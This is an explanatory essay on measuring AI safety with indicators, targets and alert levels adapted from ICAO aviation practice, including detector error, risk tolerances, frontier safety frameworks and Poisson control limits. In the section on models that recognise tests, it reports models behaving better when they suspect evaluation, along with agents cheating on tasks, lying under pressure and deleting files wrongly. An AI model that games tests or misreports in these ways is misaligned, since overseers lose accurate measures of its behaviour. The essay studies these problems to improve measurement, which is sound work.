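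If user reports change but other measures don't, users' willingness to report may have changed. For example, if reports double while the automated detector's rate stays flat, and most of the new reports are trivial, people have probably become more willing to report. The provider can check by having staff review a random sample of conversations each month, whether or not anyone complained. Because the sample doesn't depend on users' willingness to report, the rate of events found in it should change only if the conversations do. The sample has to be large, because an event that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would be expected to appear only five times in a sample of 5,000.

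Under-reporting can also happen inside the provider. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review. When human reviewers must confirm each case, the number of confirmed cases cannot exceed what they have time to review. A rate that stays level while usage doubles and the backlog grows is a bad sign. Publishing the backlog next to the rate would expose the problem.

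Reports collected by outsiders have neither of these safeguards. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts on software and discussion sites. It describes these as reports, not verified events. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe and 40.7% as negligible.

Nobody knows how many agent tasks these people ran, so the total cannot be converted into a rate. A provider can still use the collection to look up incidents involving its own agent and see whether its detector caught them.

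Managers sometimes react to under-reporting by setting a target for the number of reports. ICAO advises caution, because staff may stop reporting if they must stay below a number, and may report trivia if they must reach one. A cluster of reports just before the deadline, or a fall in the share of reports that lead to action, would suggest that staff are reporting trivia to meet the target. A target for the organisation's response is safer. *Measuring Safety Performance* suggests tracking the percentage of reporters who received feedback within ten working days, which gives people a reason to report again.

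### Changed detectors and definitions

AI providers cannot read every conversation, so they rely on automated detectors, often other AI models. When events are rare, a small change in the detector can alter the count more than any change in safety. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%. A detector finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which is about 1,000 messages. The count is then about 1,090, more than ten times the true number.

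Suppose engineers improve the detector so that it wrongly flags only 0.05%. It then reports 590 cases, and the rate falls by 46% without any change in what users or the model wrote. A chart would show a sudden drop on the day the improved detector was released, and a provider that had just launched a new safeguard might well credit the safeguard.

A provider can correct for this by running the old and new detectors on the same messages for at least one reporting period before switching. It should also avoid releasing a new model and a new detector on the same day. In this example, running both detectors would show that the new one flags 54% as many messages as the old one, and the provider could restate its baseline accordingly. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it changed some of the alignment tests for its GPT-6 Astra model and published the same model's results on the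 new versions. On the same day, it corrected figures from a health test that it had misconfigured, which shows that mistakes can also change a rate.

A provider can estimate the true number of cases if it knows its detector's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the detector flags).

True cases ≈ flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

The first detector has a precision of 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%, and a recall of 90%. The formula gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100, which is correct.

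Precision is easy to measure, because auditors only have to read a sample of the flagged messages. Recall is much harder to measure, because the detector missed only ten messages among nearly a million unflagged ones, and auditors reading at random would have to read about 100,000 to find one. The AI Security Institute used a less laborious method for its own monitor, testing it against cheating that people had already found by hand. It still treats its results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some instances. A set found by hand is also biased, because it contains the cases that people were able to notice.

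Another option is to plant cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into a set of programming tasks so that software can check whether an agent took them. This avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. A provider could pass the runs in which an agent cheated to its ordinary detector and count how many it catches. This would measure recall only for the kinds of cheating that someone thought to plant.

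Definitions also change over time. If a provider decides in March, perhaps for good reasons, that creative writing about suicide no longer counts as a sensitive conversation, its rate will change. The provider can measure how much of the change is due to the new definition by using it to reclassify a fixed set of old cases.

### Meeting the number without improving safety

Providers can also improve a number without making people safer, even when the detector is accurate and the results are recorded honestly. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first mention of self-harm would almost never give a bad answer about it, but it would abandon people who had come for help. A coding agent that asked permission before every step would rarely delete anything it wasn't asked to, until users got tired of the requests and approved them all without reading.

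The risk of distortion grows when pay depends on the target. ICAO points out that linking targets to managers' pay can change behaviour in unintended ways, and that meeting a target does not always mean that safety has improved. The usual sign of distortion is that the chosen indicator improves while related indicators stay the same or get worse. Each indicator therefore needs to be paired with a second one that would get worse if someone took a shortcut to improve the first. For example, a provider that counts bad responses to people in distress could also count how often the model points them to a person or service that can help.

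Checking related measures is useful even when nobody is gaming the target. OpenAI reported that after its October 2025 update, scores on most of its safety tests rose, but the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) on a set of factual questions went from 49% to 52%. The change is small and may be unrelated to the work on mental health, but a team that watched only the mental health scores would have missed it.

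AI developers can also take a shortcut by training the model on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Transluce released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules so that others could examine and extend the work. Outsiders can find mistakes in an open test more easily, but its results become less trustworthy once developers have had time to train on it. A good compromise is to publish part of the test and hold the rest back. If a model does much better on the published part, its developer has probably trained it on that part, deliberately or not.

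Some indicators stop being informative even when no one games them. ICAO suggests dropping those that continually report the same value, such as 0% or 100%, because they don't help managers make decisions. Before retiring an indicator that always shows zero, an AI provider should test its detector with a planted case. If the detector misses it, the zeros are not evidence that there were no cases. If a test has become too easy, the provider can replace it with a harder one and run both for a while so that the new baseline isn't mistaken for a sudden decline in safety.

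### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an aircraft engine, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can often tell from its input that the situation is artificial. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in an evaluation.

This casts some doubt on low rates of misbehaviour in tests, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will misbehave less often in tests than in use. Trends in test results can mislead too. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of test runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not, and it suspects a test in 80% of runs. Its overall rate is 3.6%. If its successor cheats at the same two rates but suspects a test in 95% of runs, the overall rate drops to 2.4%. The provider would report that cheating had fallen by a third, although the new model was no safer in use.

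Providers should therefore publish the share of runs in which the model said it suspected a test, and report the rate of the measured behaviour separately for runs with and without such statements. A large gap would suggest, but not prove, that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. Building tests from real tasks should make them harder to recognise. The most direct check is to look for the same behaviour in a sample of real use. If the tests are representative, a model that cheats in 2.4% of test runs should not cheat in 10% of comparable real tasks.

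## Setting the target

Once a provider has chosen an indicator and trusts its count, it needs a target. It can base the target on its own past results, the most harm it is prepared to tolerate, or how well people or an existing system do the same job. These approaches often give different targets, and AI providers have so far published very few.

### Improving on a baseline

In ICAO's runway example, an organisation aims to cut its rate of excursions from 100 per million movements in 2018 to 50 in 2022, with targets of 78, 64 and 55 in the years between. ICAO correctly describes this as an average reduction of 12.5 a year, but wrongly adds that it is a reduction of about 12% each year. The yearly cuts are 22%, 18%, 14% and 9%. Four cuts of 12% would leave the rate at about 60, and halving it in four years at a constant percentage would require a cut of about 16% a year.

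The shape of the path affects who passes:

| Path from 100 to 50 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO's example | 78 | 64 | 55 | 50 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 84 | 71 | 59 | 50 |
| Equal steps | 87.5 | 75 | 62.5 | 50 |

An organisation with a rate of 80 in 2019 would miss ICAO's target but meet the other two. An organisation therefore needs a reason for the path it chooses. ICAO's organisation expects faster progress at first. An AI provider that plans to release a new safeguard in September should expect little change in its rate before then and a sudden drop afterwards.

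The main advantage of this method is that an organisation needs only its own records, and perhaps those of similar organisations, which ICAO suggests using as a benchmark. The weakness is that a baseline shows how often something happens but not how often would be acceptable. The organisation in the example simply judges that 100 excursions are too many. If it had started at 200, halving the rate would have given it a target of 100.

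An organisation can also meet a target by luck. If excursions occur independently of one another, an organisation with a million movements a year would expect 100 excursions at the 2018 rate, and would have only about a 1% chance of recording fewer than 78 without any real improvement. An organisation with 100,000 movements would expect ten, and would have about a 22% chance of recording seven or fewer and so meeting its first target without improving. The risk is even greater if managers chose the objective because 2018 was an unusually bad year, since the next year would probably have been better anyway.

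Averaging several years of data gives a steadier baseline, but few AI providers have several comparable years. A new model can abruptly halve or double an error rate. The provider should therefore measure the baseline on the model it is about to replace and set the target as an improvement on that baseline.

The provider should also check how much total harm the target would allow. The coding agent in the earlier example made 12 harmful deletions per 100,000 tasks, or 240 in a month with 2 million tasks. If the target is to halve that rate and usage grows to 5 million tasks a month, the provider can meet the target while harmful deletions rise to 300 a month.

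ICAO advises leaving some indicators without targets, such as counts of safety reports. When the right value is unknown, an organisation can commit to a direction instead, such as fewer events each year. ICAO also warns that people may relax once they have met a target, and that departments may argue over who caused a miss instead of working together. For an AI provider with three months of data on a new kind of incident, watching the trend for a while is usually better than setting an arbitrary target.

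### Working down from a tolerable risk

A provider can instead start from the harm it wants to avoid. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers first set a risk tolerance, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. For example, a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million of damage has an expected cost of $5 million a year.

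A 10% chance of losing $50 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5 million, but many people would consider the risk of the larger loss worse. It is therefore better to state probability and severity separately than to give only their product. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators in other industries commonly set several such pairs, with severity measured in deaths. Where severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues would accept a described scenario with a probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

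Nobody can directly measure a yearly probability of disaster, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into pairs of thresholds. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, most often the model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of interactions per month in which users get past them. If the model reaches the threshold for the risk indicator, the provider must meet the threshold for the control indicator.

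A risk model describes, step by step, how harm could occur and assigns a probability to each step. It connects the two thresholds to the tolerance, so once the provider has fixed any two of these three values, the model determines the third.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, its developer must protect it from theft to a specified security level so that the chance of $500 million of economic damage stays below 1% a year. A developer that cannot reach that level must pause development until it can.

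Some invented numbers show how a tolerance becomes a target for safeguards. Suppose a provider tolerates a 1% chance per year that its model makes the difference in a major cyberattack. Experts estimate that 20 capable groups will try to use the model each year, and that any group that gets past the safeguards gains an extra 0.5% chance of success. If a share *s* of the groups gets past, then:

Expected extra attacks per year = 20 × *s* × 0.005 = 0.1 × *s*

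This has to stay below 0.01, so *s* has to stay below 10%. If the next model is better at hacking and gives each group an extra 2% chance, the provider has to tighten the limit on *s* to 2.5%.

The weak point in this calculation is the 0.5% estimate. If the true figure is 5%, the provider can let only 1% of the groups through. If it is 0.05%, the provider would stay within its tolerance even with no safeguards. Even careful testing of the safeguards cannot make up for a tenfold error in that estimate.

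Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds directly concern harm to society. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may unknowingly accept far more danger from hacking than from biological threats. Setting the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

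But risk is much harder to evaluate than capability. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

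Someone also has to choose the tolerable level of risk. Regulators have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, copied limits from other industries, or weighed costs against benefits. Copying is the most common approach, but the limits differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

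The scope of a limit matters as much as its value. US rocket launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI provider that accepts a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of ten independent kinds of attack accepts an overall yearly chance of almost 10%.

Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk posed by attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how an AI system with a given test score would change each factor in the risk model, such as an attacker's chance of carrying out a particular step. A computer simulation combines their answers into a distribution of possible risk levels.

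*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of procedure to hacking. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them. Language models also supplied estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values.

A distribution shows uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, but the provider must decide beforehand which part of it to compare with the tolerance. The average estimate could be within the tolerance while the pessimistic end is ten times above it. The numbers also still depend on the judgement of a few people. As late as September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from a workshop on the subject, described a "critical need" for quantitative methods. The advice from 2024 to let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine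 them still seems right.

### Comparing with people or an existing system

Where people already do the same job, a provider can avoid much of this guesswork by measuring how well they do it. The best-known example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

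This kind of comparison measures actual harm and is easy to understand, but it is hard to make fair. The human drivers have to be on similar roads, and crashes have to be counted the same way for both sides, which is easier for injuries than for scrapes that many drivers never report. The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. And a car that had fewer crashes overall but more with cyclists would shift some of the risk onto people who never chose to ride in it.

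Human drivers' performance is useful as a minimum for entering service, but matching it would be a poor target for Waymo now. Its cars could have five times as many injury crashes per mile as they do now and still do slightly better than people. Once its cars are in service, the company can try to improve on its own baseline.

Many AI systems have no human counterpart, so the provider has to choose what to compare them with. For a chatbot talking to a suicidal person, a trained crisis counsellor would be a demanding comparator and a web search a weaker one. Many users would otherwise have talked to nobody. The right choice depends on the decision. When deciding whether to offer the service, the provider should ask what its users would have done without it. For deciding how well the chatbot should respond, the counsellor is the better standard, because having nobody else to talk to does not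 make bad advice acceptable.

For a coding agent, the provider could measure how often human programmers wrongly delete files in similar tasks. If the agent replaces those programmers and matches their rate, the total number of wrongful deletions stays the same. If it takes on work that nobody would otherwise have done, every wrongful deletion is additional harm, so matching the human rate is less reassuring.

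For misuse, the concern is a model that outperforms people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 54% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, against a human baseline of 22%. It adds that such baselines probably underestimate experts working on questions they know well. Neither figure shows how much the model would help an attacker. Measuring that requires comparing an attacker who has the model with the same attacker without it.

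Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this added risk in absolute terms. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. They also point out that "without the model" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the attacker has no AI or that the attacker has a competitor's. If every company compares its new model with what is already on the market, each can behave recklessly because the others do. If each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. Comparing every new model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, prevents this.

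A provider can also combine these methods. Suppose human programmers make four harmful deletions per 100,000 tasks and the coding agent makes 12. The provider could adopt four as its long-term objective and set milestones of eight for next year and six for the year after. It could not phase in the reduction this way if four were its risk tolerance, because a tolerance applies immediately. The provider would have to restrict the agent at once, perhaps by requiring the user to confirm every deletion.

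### What AI providers have committed to

Few providers have stated a tolerance that anyone could apply in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, giving less credit for wording such as "we may consider" than for a firm commitment. Two researchers divided the topics between them and gave the first scores, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

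The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

Companies most often left out the probability of harm they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no acceptable probability for it. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent, including widespread economic damage from fraud, also without a probability. Without that limit, a company can describe the worst outcomes in detail and still accept almost any risk of causing them.

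The scores call for some caution. The assessment comes from SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework of Campos and colleagues, and measures companies against that framework, so a low score partly shows that a company manages risk differently from what SaferAI recommends. Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the assessment, and SaferAI helped G42, one of the 12 companies, to write its document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, that they assessed written commitments and not practice, and that a company could score well with badly chosen thresholds. But the finding that no framework expressed a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability depends little on the scoring, and readers can check it themselves.

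The assessment also found clauses in which OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly against what competitors do, which lets the comparator drift. Anthropic, for instance, might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without those safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Several companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late to be included in the assessment. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it updated in April 2026, announced "tracked capability levels" in some areas of risk. These add another level of ability to watch for but do not state how much risk is tolerable.

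The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies were more complete than before but still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The index uses its own grading scheme, so it does not show whether any company would now score above 25% on risk tolerance.

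### xAI's two numbers

The main exception was xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

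MASK works in three steps. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has an incentive to lie, separately asks what it believes, and compares the answers. The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, gives results on a modified version of this test and on several others for which xAI had set no limit:

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | xAI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% | Under 50% |
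| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Not given | No figure; the input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests | Under 5% |
| Malicious agent tasks not refused (AgentHarm) | Not given | 30% | None |
| Attacks that succeed through instructions hidden in data (AgentDojo) | Not given | 33% | None |
| Cooperation with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 32% | None |

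On honesty, the new model improved considerably, but both it and the old model were well within the limit. A model that lied in 49% of cases would also have passed, so the limit did nothing to secure the improvement. On the more dangerous subject, the card does not give the figure needed to check the limit. The last row shows a clear deterioration, which xAI attributes to the model becoming better at following system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives it.

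Both limits are only weakly connected to harm. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, so the true danger could be much lower, or higher if the attacker is persistent and skilled. xAI could have reduced this uncertainty by publishing a risk model to show why 5% is low enough and 10% is not. The connection is even less direct for MASK, because lying under pressure in a test conversation is several steps away from escaping human control.

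*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them provides little evidence of safety. It also objects to xAI's handling of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. xAI argued that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant, but the deployment condition made no exception for programming models.

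The critic could hold xAI to its limit because the limit was a definite number. No one could have done that with a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low". Even a badly chosen threshold can expose a company that makes excuses, as long as the company publishes its results and doesn't change the threshold.

xAI did not keep it. Neither number appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026 and draws on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Later results may not be comparable with the old limit either, since the test listed in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is a variant called MASK-Rectified.

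The new framework is closer in one respect to what Campos and colleagues want. xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of each major risk, allowing a safety margin, and proceeding only if the risk is acceptable. But it does not state what probability or severity it would accept, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has failed.

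## Calculating alert levels from past data

An alert level shows when a month is bad enough to investigate, which a target does not. Aviation organisations usually measure how much the rate varied in the past and set alert levels above most of that variation. A spreadsheet can do this in minutes, but these levels may not reliably separate real problems from chance. ICAO's own sample data can be used to check this.

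### ICAO's method

An appendix to the 2013 edition of ICAO's manual, *SSP Safety Performance Indicators*, gives the procedure:

1. Take the indicator's values for the preceding period, such as 12 monthly rates, and calculate their average.
2. Calculate their standard deviation (SD).
3. Draw three lines, at the average plus 1 SD, plus 2 SD and plus 3 SD.
4. Raise an alert in the new period if one month is above the +3 SD line, two consecutive months are above the +2 SD line, or three consecutive months are above the +1 SD line.
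5. Recalculate the lines for the next period.

ICAO uses the population SD, which divides by the number of values, *N*:

SD = √(sum of (value − average)² ÷ *N*)

ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which average 3. Each rate differs from the average by 0.5, so the standard deviation (SD) is 0.5. The alert levels for the next year are one, two and three SDs above the average, at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Statisticians who treat past values as a sample divide by *N* − 1 instead of *N*, which would raise the SD to 0.58 and the top alert level to 4.7. Neither SD estimate is reliable with only four values.

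The 2018 manual keeps the SD method as one option. It suggests managers may need to act when the trend passes +1 or +2 SD, and drops the rules about consecutive months. Regulators still use the older form. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of an SMS Manual*, revised in 2025, recommends the same three lines, reset every one or two years.

### ICAO's monthly table

ICAO's training module applies the method to a state's reportable incidents. Rates are per 1,000 flight hours.

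| Month | Flight hours, preceding year | Incidents | Rate | Flight hours, current year | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 51,837 | 10 | 0.19 | 51,635 | 9 | 0.17 |
| February | 48,406 | 15 | 0.31 | 44,295 | 8 | 0.18 |
| March | 53,354 | 7 | 0.13 | 48,323 | 10 | 0.21 |
| April | 52,513 | 4 | 0.08 | 47,176 | 11 | 0.23 |
| May | 54,037 | 9 | 0.17 | 47,469 | 13 | 0.27 |
| June | 52,673 | 6 | 0.11 | | | |
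| July | 54,086 | 5 | 0.09 | | | |
| August | 54,043 | 13 | 0.24 | | | |
| September | 52,383 | 7 | 0.13 | | | |
| October | 53,042 | 10 | 0.19 | | | |
| November | 51,353 | 7 | 0.14 | | | |
| December | 53,006 | 9 | 0.17 | | | |

The preceding year had 102 incidents. Its monthly rates have an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts the alert levels at 0.23, 0.29 and 0.35. The target is 0.15.

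April and May of the current year are both above the +1 SD line, which is 0.225 before rounding. Neither reaches the +2 SD line, so there is no breach yet. If June is also above the +1 SD line, that would be a breach, and at May's traffic 11 incidents would be enough to cause it.

The months have to be consecutive. A quiz in the module describes a year in which April, June and October were above the +1 SD line, and the correct answer is that no breach occurred. This requirement is sensible because chance alone would put three or more months above the line in about 27% of years.

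The rules don't cover a steady climb, though, and the current year's rate has risen every month. The state had 51 incidents from January to May, compared with about 39 expected at the old rate. If the old rate were exactly right, 51 or more incidents would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A safety manager would have good reason to start investigating in May.

### How much of the variation is chance

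If incidents happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate, the number in a month follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of *m* incidents a month, the probability of exactly *k* is:

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

In this distribution, the variance (the square of the SD) equals the mean, so anyone who knows the average count also knows how much the count should vary by chance. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) uses this property to derive control limits.

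ICAO's monthly counts have a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 9.4, so they vary about as much as they would by chance. After allowing for the small differences in flight hours, at least this much variation would occur by chance in roughly one year in five. February's 15 incidents need no special explanation, since a month that bad should occur in more than a quarter of years. An investigator asked to explain February's count might well report a cause that had nothing to do with it.

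The twelve months of data show that most of the ups and downs in this table are the kind that would continue if nothing changed, but they cannot prove that chance was the only factor.

### False alarms and missed increases

An alert level can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed, or by not raising one when something has. Statisticians describe both failures with the average run length, which is the average number of checks until an alarm. If each check has the same independent probability *p* of an alarm, the average run length is 1 ÷ *p*. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the standard figure of about one false alarm in 370 checks for 3 SD limits. This figure assumes a normal distribution and counts alarms for both unusually low and unusually high values.

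ICAO's lines concern only high values, and the counts are small, so it is better to calculate the probability of crossing a line directly from the Poisson distribution. At the preceding year's average traffic of about 52,600 hours a month, it takes 19 incidents to exceed the +3 SD line. With an average of 8.5 incidents a month, the probability of 19 or more in a given month is 0.13%. If the incident rate doubles, the average becomes 17 and the probability rises to 34%. A state whose incident rate had doubled would therefore stay below the line in about two months out of three.

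The two rules on consecutive months help a good deal:

| True incident rate | Average time to an alarm, +3 SD rule only | Average time to an alarm, all three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64 years | 19 years |
| 50% higher | 17 months | 6 months |
| Doubled | 2.9 months | 2.1 months |

With all three rules, the state has a 92% chance of detecting a doubled rate within three months, compared with 72% for the +3 SD rule alone. False alarms become about three times as frequent, but they are still few because the +3 SD rule alone produces only one in 64 years. Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*, the documentation for a statistics program, reports a similar trade-off, in which adding three further tests to a 3 SD limit raises false alarms from one in 370 checks to about one in 92.

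Rounding the +1 SD line from 0.225 to 0.23 would also increase the average time between false alarms from 19 years to 40, because a month with 12 incidents at average traffic falls between the two values. The state would also notice real increases later.

One reading of the 2018 manual is that an organisation should act on any single month above the +1 SD line. About 15% of ordinary months are above that line, so this rule would produce nearly two false alarms a year for each indicator.

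These figures are correct only if the old average is exact. An average based on 102 incidents has a margin of error of about 10% either way. If the true rate had been 10% higher all along, the three rules would raise a false alarm about every six years instead of every 19.

### What a bad or slowly worsening past does to the lines

ICAO acknowledges that a more volatile past usually produces a more generous alert level. Suppose February of the preceding year had seen 25 incidents instead of 15. That one month would have raised the average rate to 0.18, almost doubled the SD to 0.11, and moved the +3 SD line from 0.35 to 0.51. A state that normally averaged 8.5 incidents a month could then average 17 a month for the next year and exceed the line only about 1.5% of the time.

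The organisation can avoid this by examining the baseline before using it. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) treat this as a separate phase, in which analysts use past data to establish what normal operation looks like. If February's incidents came from a faulty radar that engineers have since replaced, analysts should remove February from the baseline. If nobody knows the cause, removing February is harder to justify, because similar incidents could happen again.

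Resetting alert levels every year can hide a steady rise in incidents. If the incident rate in ICAO's example rose by 10% a year, the three rules would at first trigger an alarm in only about one year in seven. Each January the alert levels would be reset from the higher rate, and after a little more than seven years the rate would have doubled. Keeping a line from a fixed reference year on the same chart makes this rise visible. The organisation should move that line only for a stated reason, such as a new definition of an incident.

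False alarms also become more frequent as indicators are added. A single indicator under the three rules has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. With 20 independent indicators, the chance of at least one is about 60%. An AI provider that checked 100 indicators every day, with the same false-alarm rate per check, would get about three false alarms a week, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

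The provider can instead decide how many false alarms it will accept in total and calculate the alert levels from that. If it checks 100 indicators daily and accepts one false alarm a year, each check can have a 1 in 36,500 chance of a false alarm. This puts the alert level about 4 standard deviations above the mean if the values are roughly normally distributed. A higher alert level delays the detection of real increases, so it is often better to check fewer indicators, or to check most of them weekly.

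Adjustments of this kind don't make the alert level a measure of what is acceptable. Like a target based on past results, an alert level calculated from a terrible but steady record would permit equally terrible results. The Tanzanian guidance nevertheless treats the number of occurrences as acceptable, "i.e. not abnormal", so long as the rate doesn't breach the alert level.

### Limits that follow the traffic

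ICAO's lines stay at the same height all year, whatever the traffic. Chance affects a rate less when there is more activity, so a fixed line becomes too loose as traffic grows and too tight as it shrinks. Control charts for rates solve this with a limit that depends on exposure. If *r* is the baseline rate and *n* the current month's exposure:

Alert level = *r* + 3 × √(*r* ÷ *n*)

In ICAO's example, *r* is 0.162 incidents per 1,000 hours. At the average traffic of 52.6 thousand hours, the alert level is 0.33, close to ICAO's 0.35. If traffic grew tenfold, the alert level would fall to 0.21, and a doubled incident rate would exceed it almost every month. The same doubled rate would exceed the fixed line at 0.35 in only about 15% of months. If traffic fell to a tenth, two incidents would exceed the fixed line, which would happen by chance in one month out of five. Tenfold growth is rare in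 aviation, but an AI provider may see it within a year or two of launching a product.

For small counts, reading the limit from the Poisson distribution itself is more accurate. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* does this for unexpected removals of aircraft parts. An airline removed 62 autopilot amplifiers in 36,840 hours of use, so it should expect about 10 removals in a quarter with 5,895 hours. The alert level is 15, because chance alone would keep the count at or below 15 in 95% of such quarters. The airline removed 12, so there was no alert.

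In the advisory's other example, the airline expected five removals of a temperature control valve and had nine. Transport Canada reads a limit of eight from a printed graph and declares an alert. If the expected rate of five were correct, the exact probability of eight or fewer removals would be only 93%, and of nine or fewer, 97%. A strict 95% limit would therefore be nine, and nine removals would not have triggered an alert. A spreadsheet gives the exact probabilities, so the graph is no longer needed.

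### Allowing for extra variation

The Poisson formulas assume that events are independent, but AI incidents often aren't. A new way to get past a model's safeguards can spread across a forum in an afternoon, and a faulty software update can make thousands of agents fail in the same way. Counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, a pattern statisticians call overdispersion.

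To compare the variation in monthly counts with chance, the provider squares the difference between each past month's actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the number of months minus one. The answer, *φ*, is about 1 when the variation is pure chance. For ICAO's table *φ* is 1.3, but twelve months is too little data to distinguish this from 1.

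Suppose a provider expects 100 incidents a month and *φ* is 4. The Poisson SD is 10, which would put a 3 SD limit at 130. But the true SD is 20, so the limit should be 160. About one ordinary month in 15 would exceed 130, so a provider that didn't adjust for *φ* would get a false alarm nearly every year from each indicator and might conclude that alert levels don't work.

Such a misleading alarm can at least reveal the bad assumption behind it. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) deliberately treats a set of industrial particle counts as Poisson with a mean of 1.48. Under that assumption, an alarm set at six or more particles should go off falsely about once in 239 counts. It went off at the 13th count, and the paper concludes that the Poisson model does not fit the data.

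A short baseline adds uncertainty of its own. Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, give a formula that covers both problems. With *E* as the expected count, *n* as the current exposure and *N* as the total exposure in the baseline, it can be written as:

Alert level for the count = *E* + 3 × √(*φ* × *E* × (1 + *n* ÷ *N*))

The alert level for ICAO's state is 19 incidents with 12 months of baseline data. It would be almost 23 with one month of data and the same *φ*.

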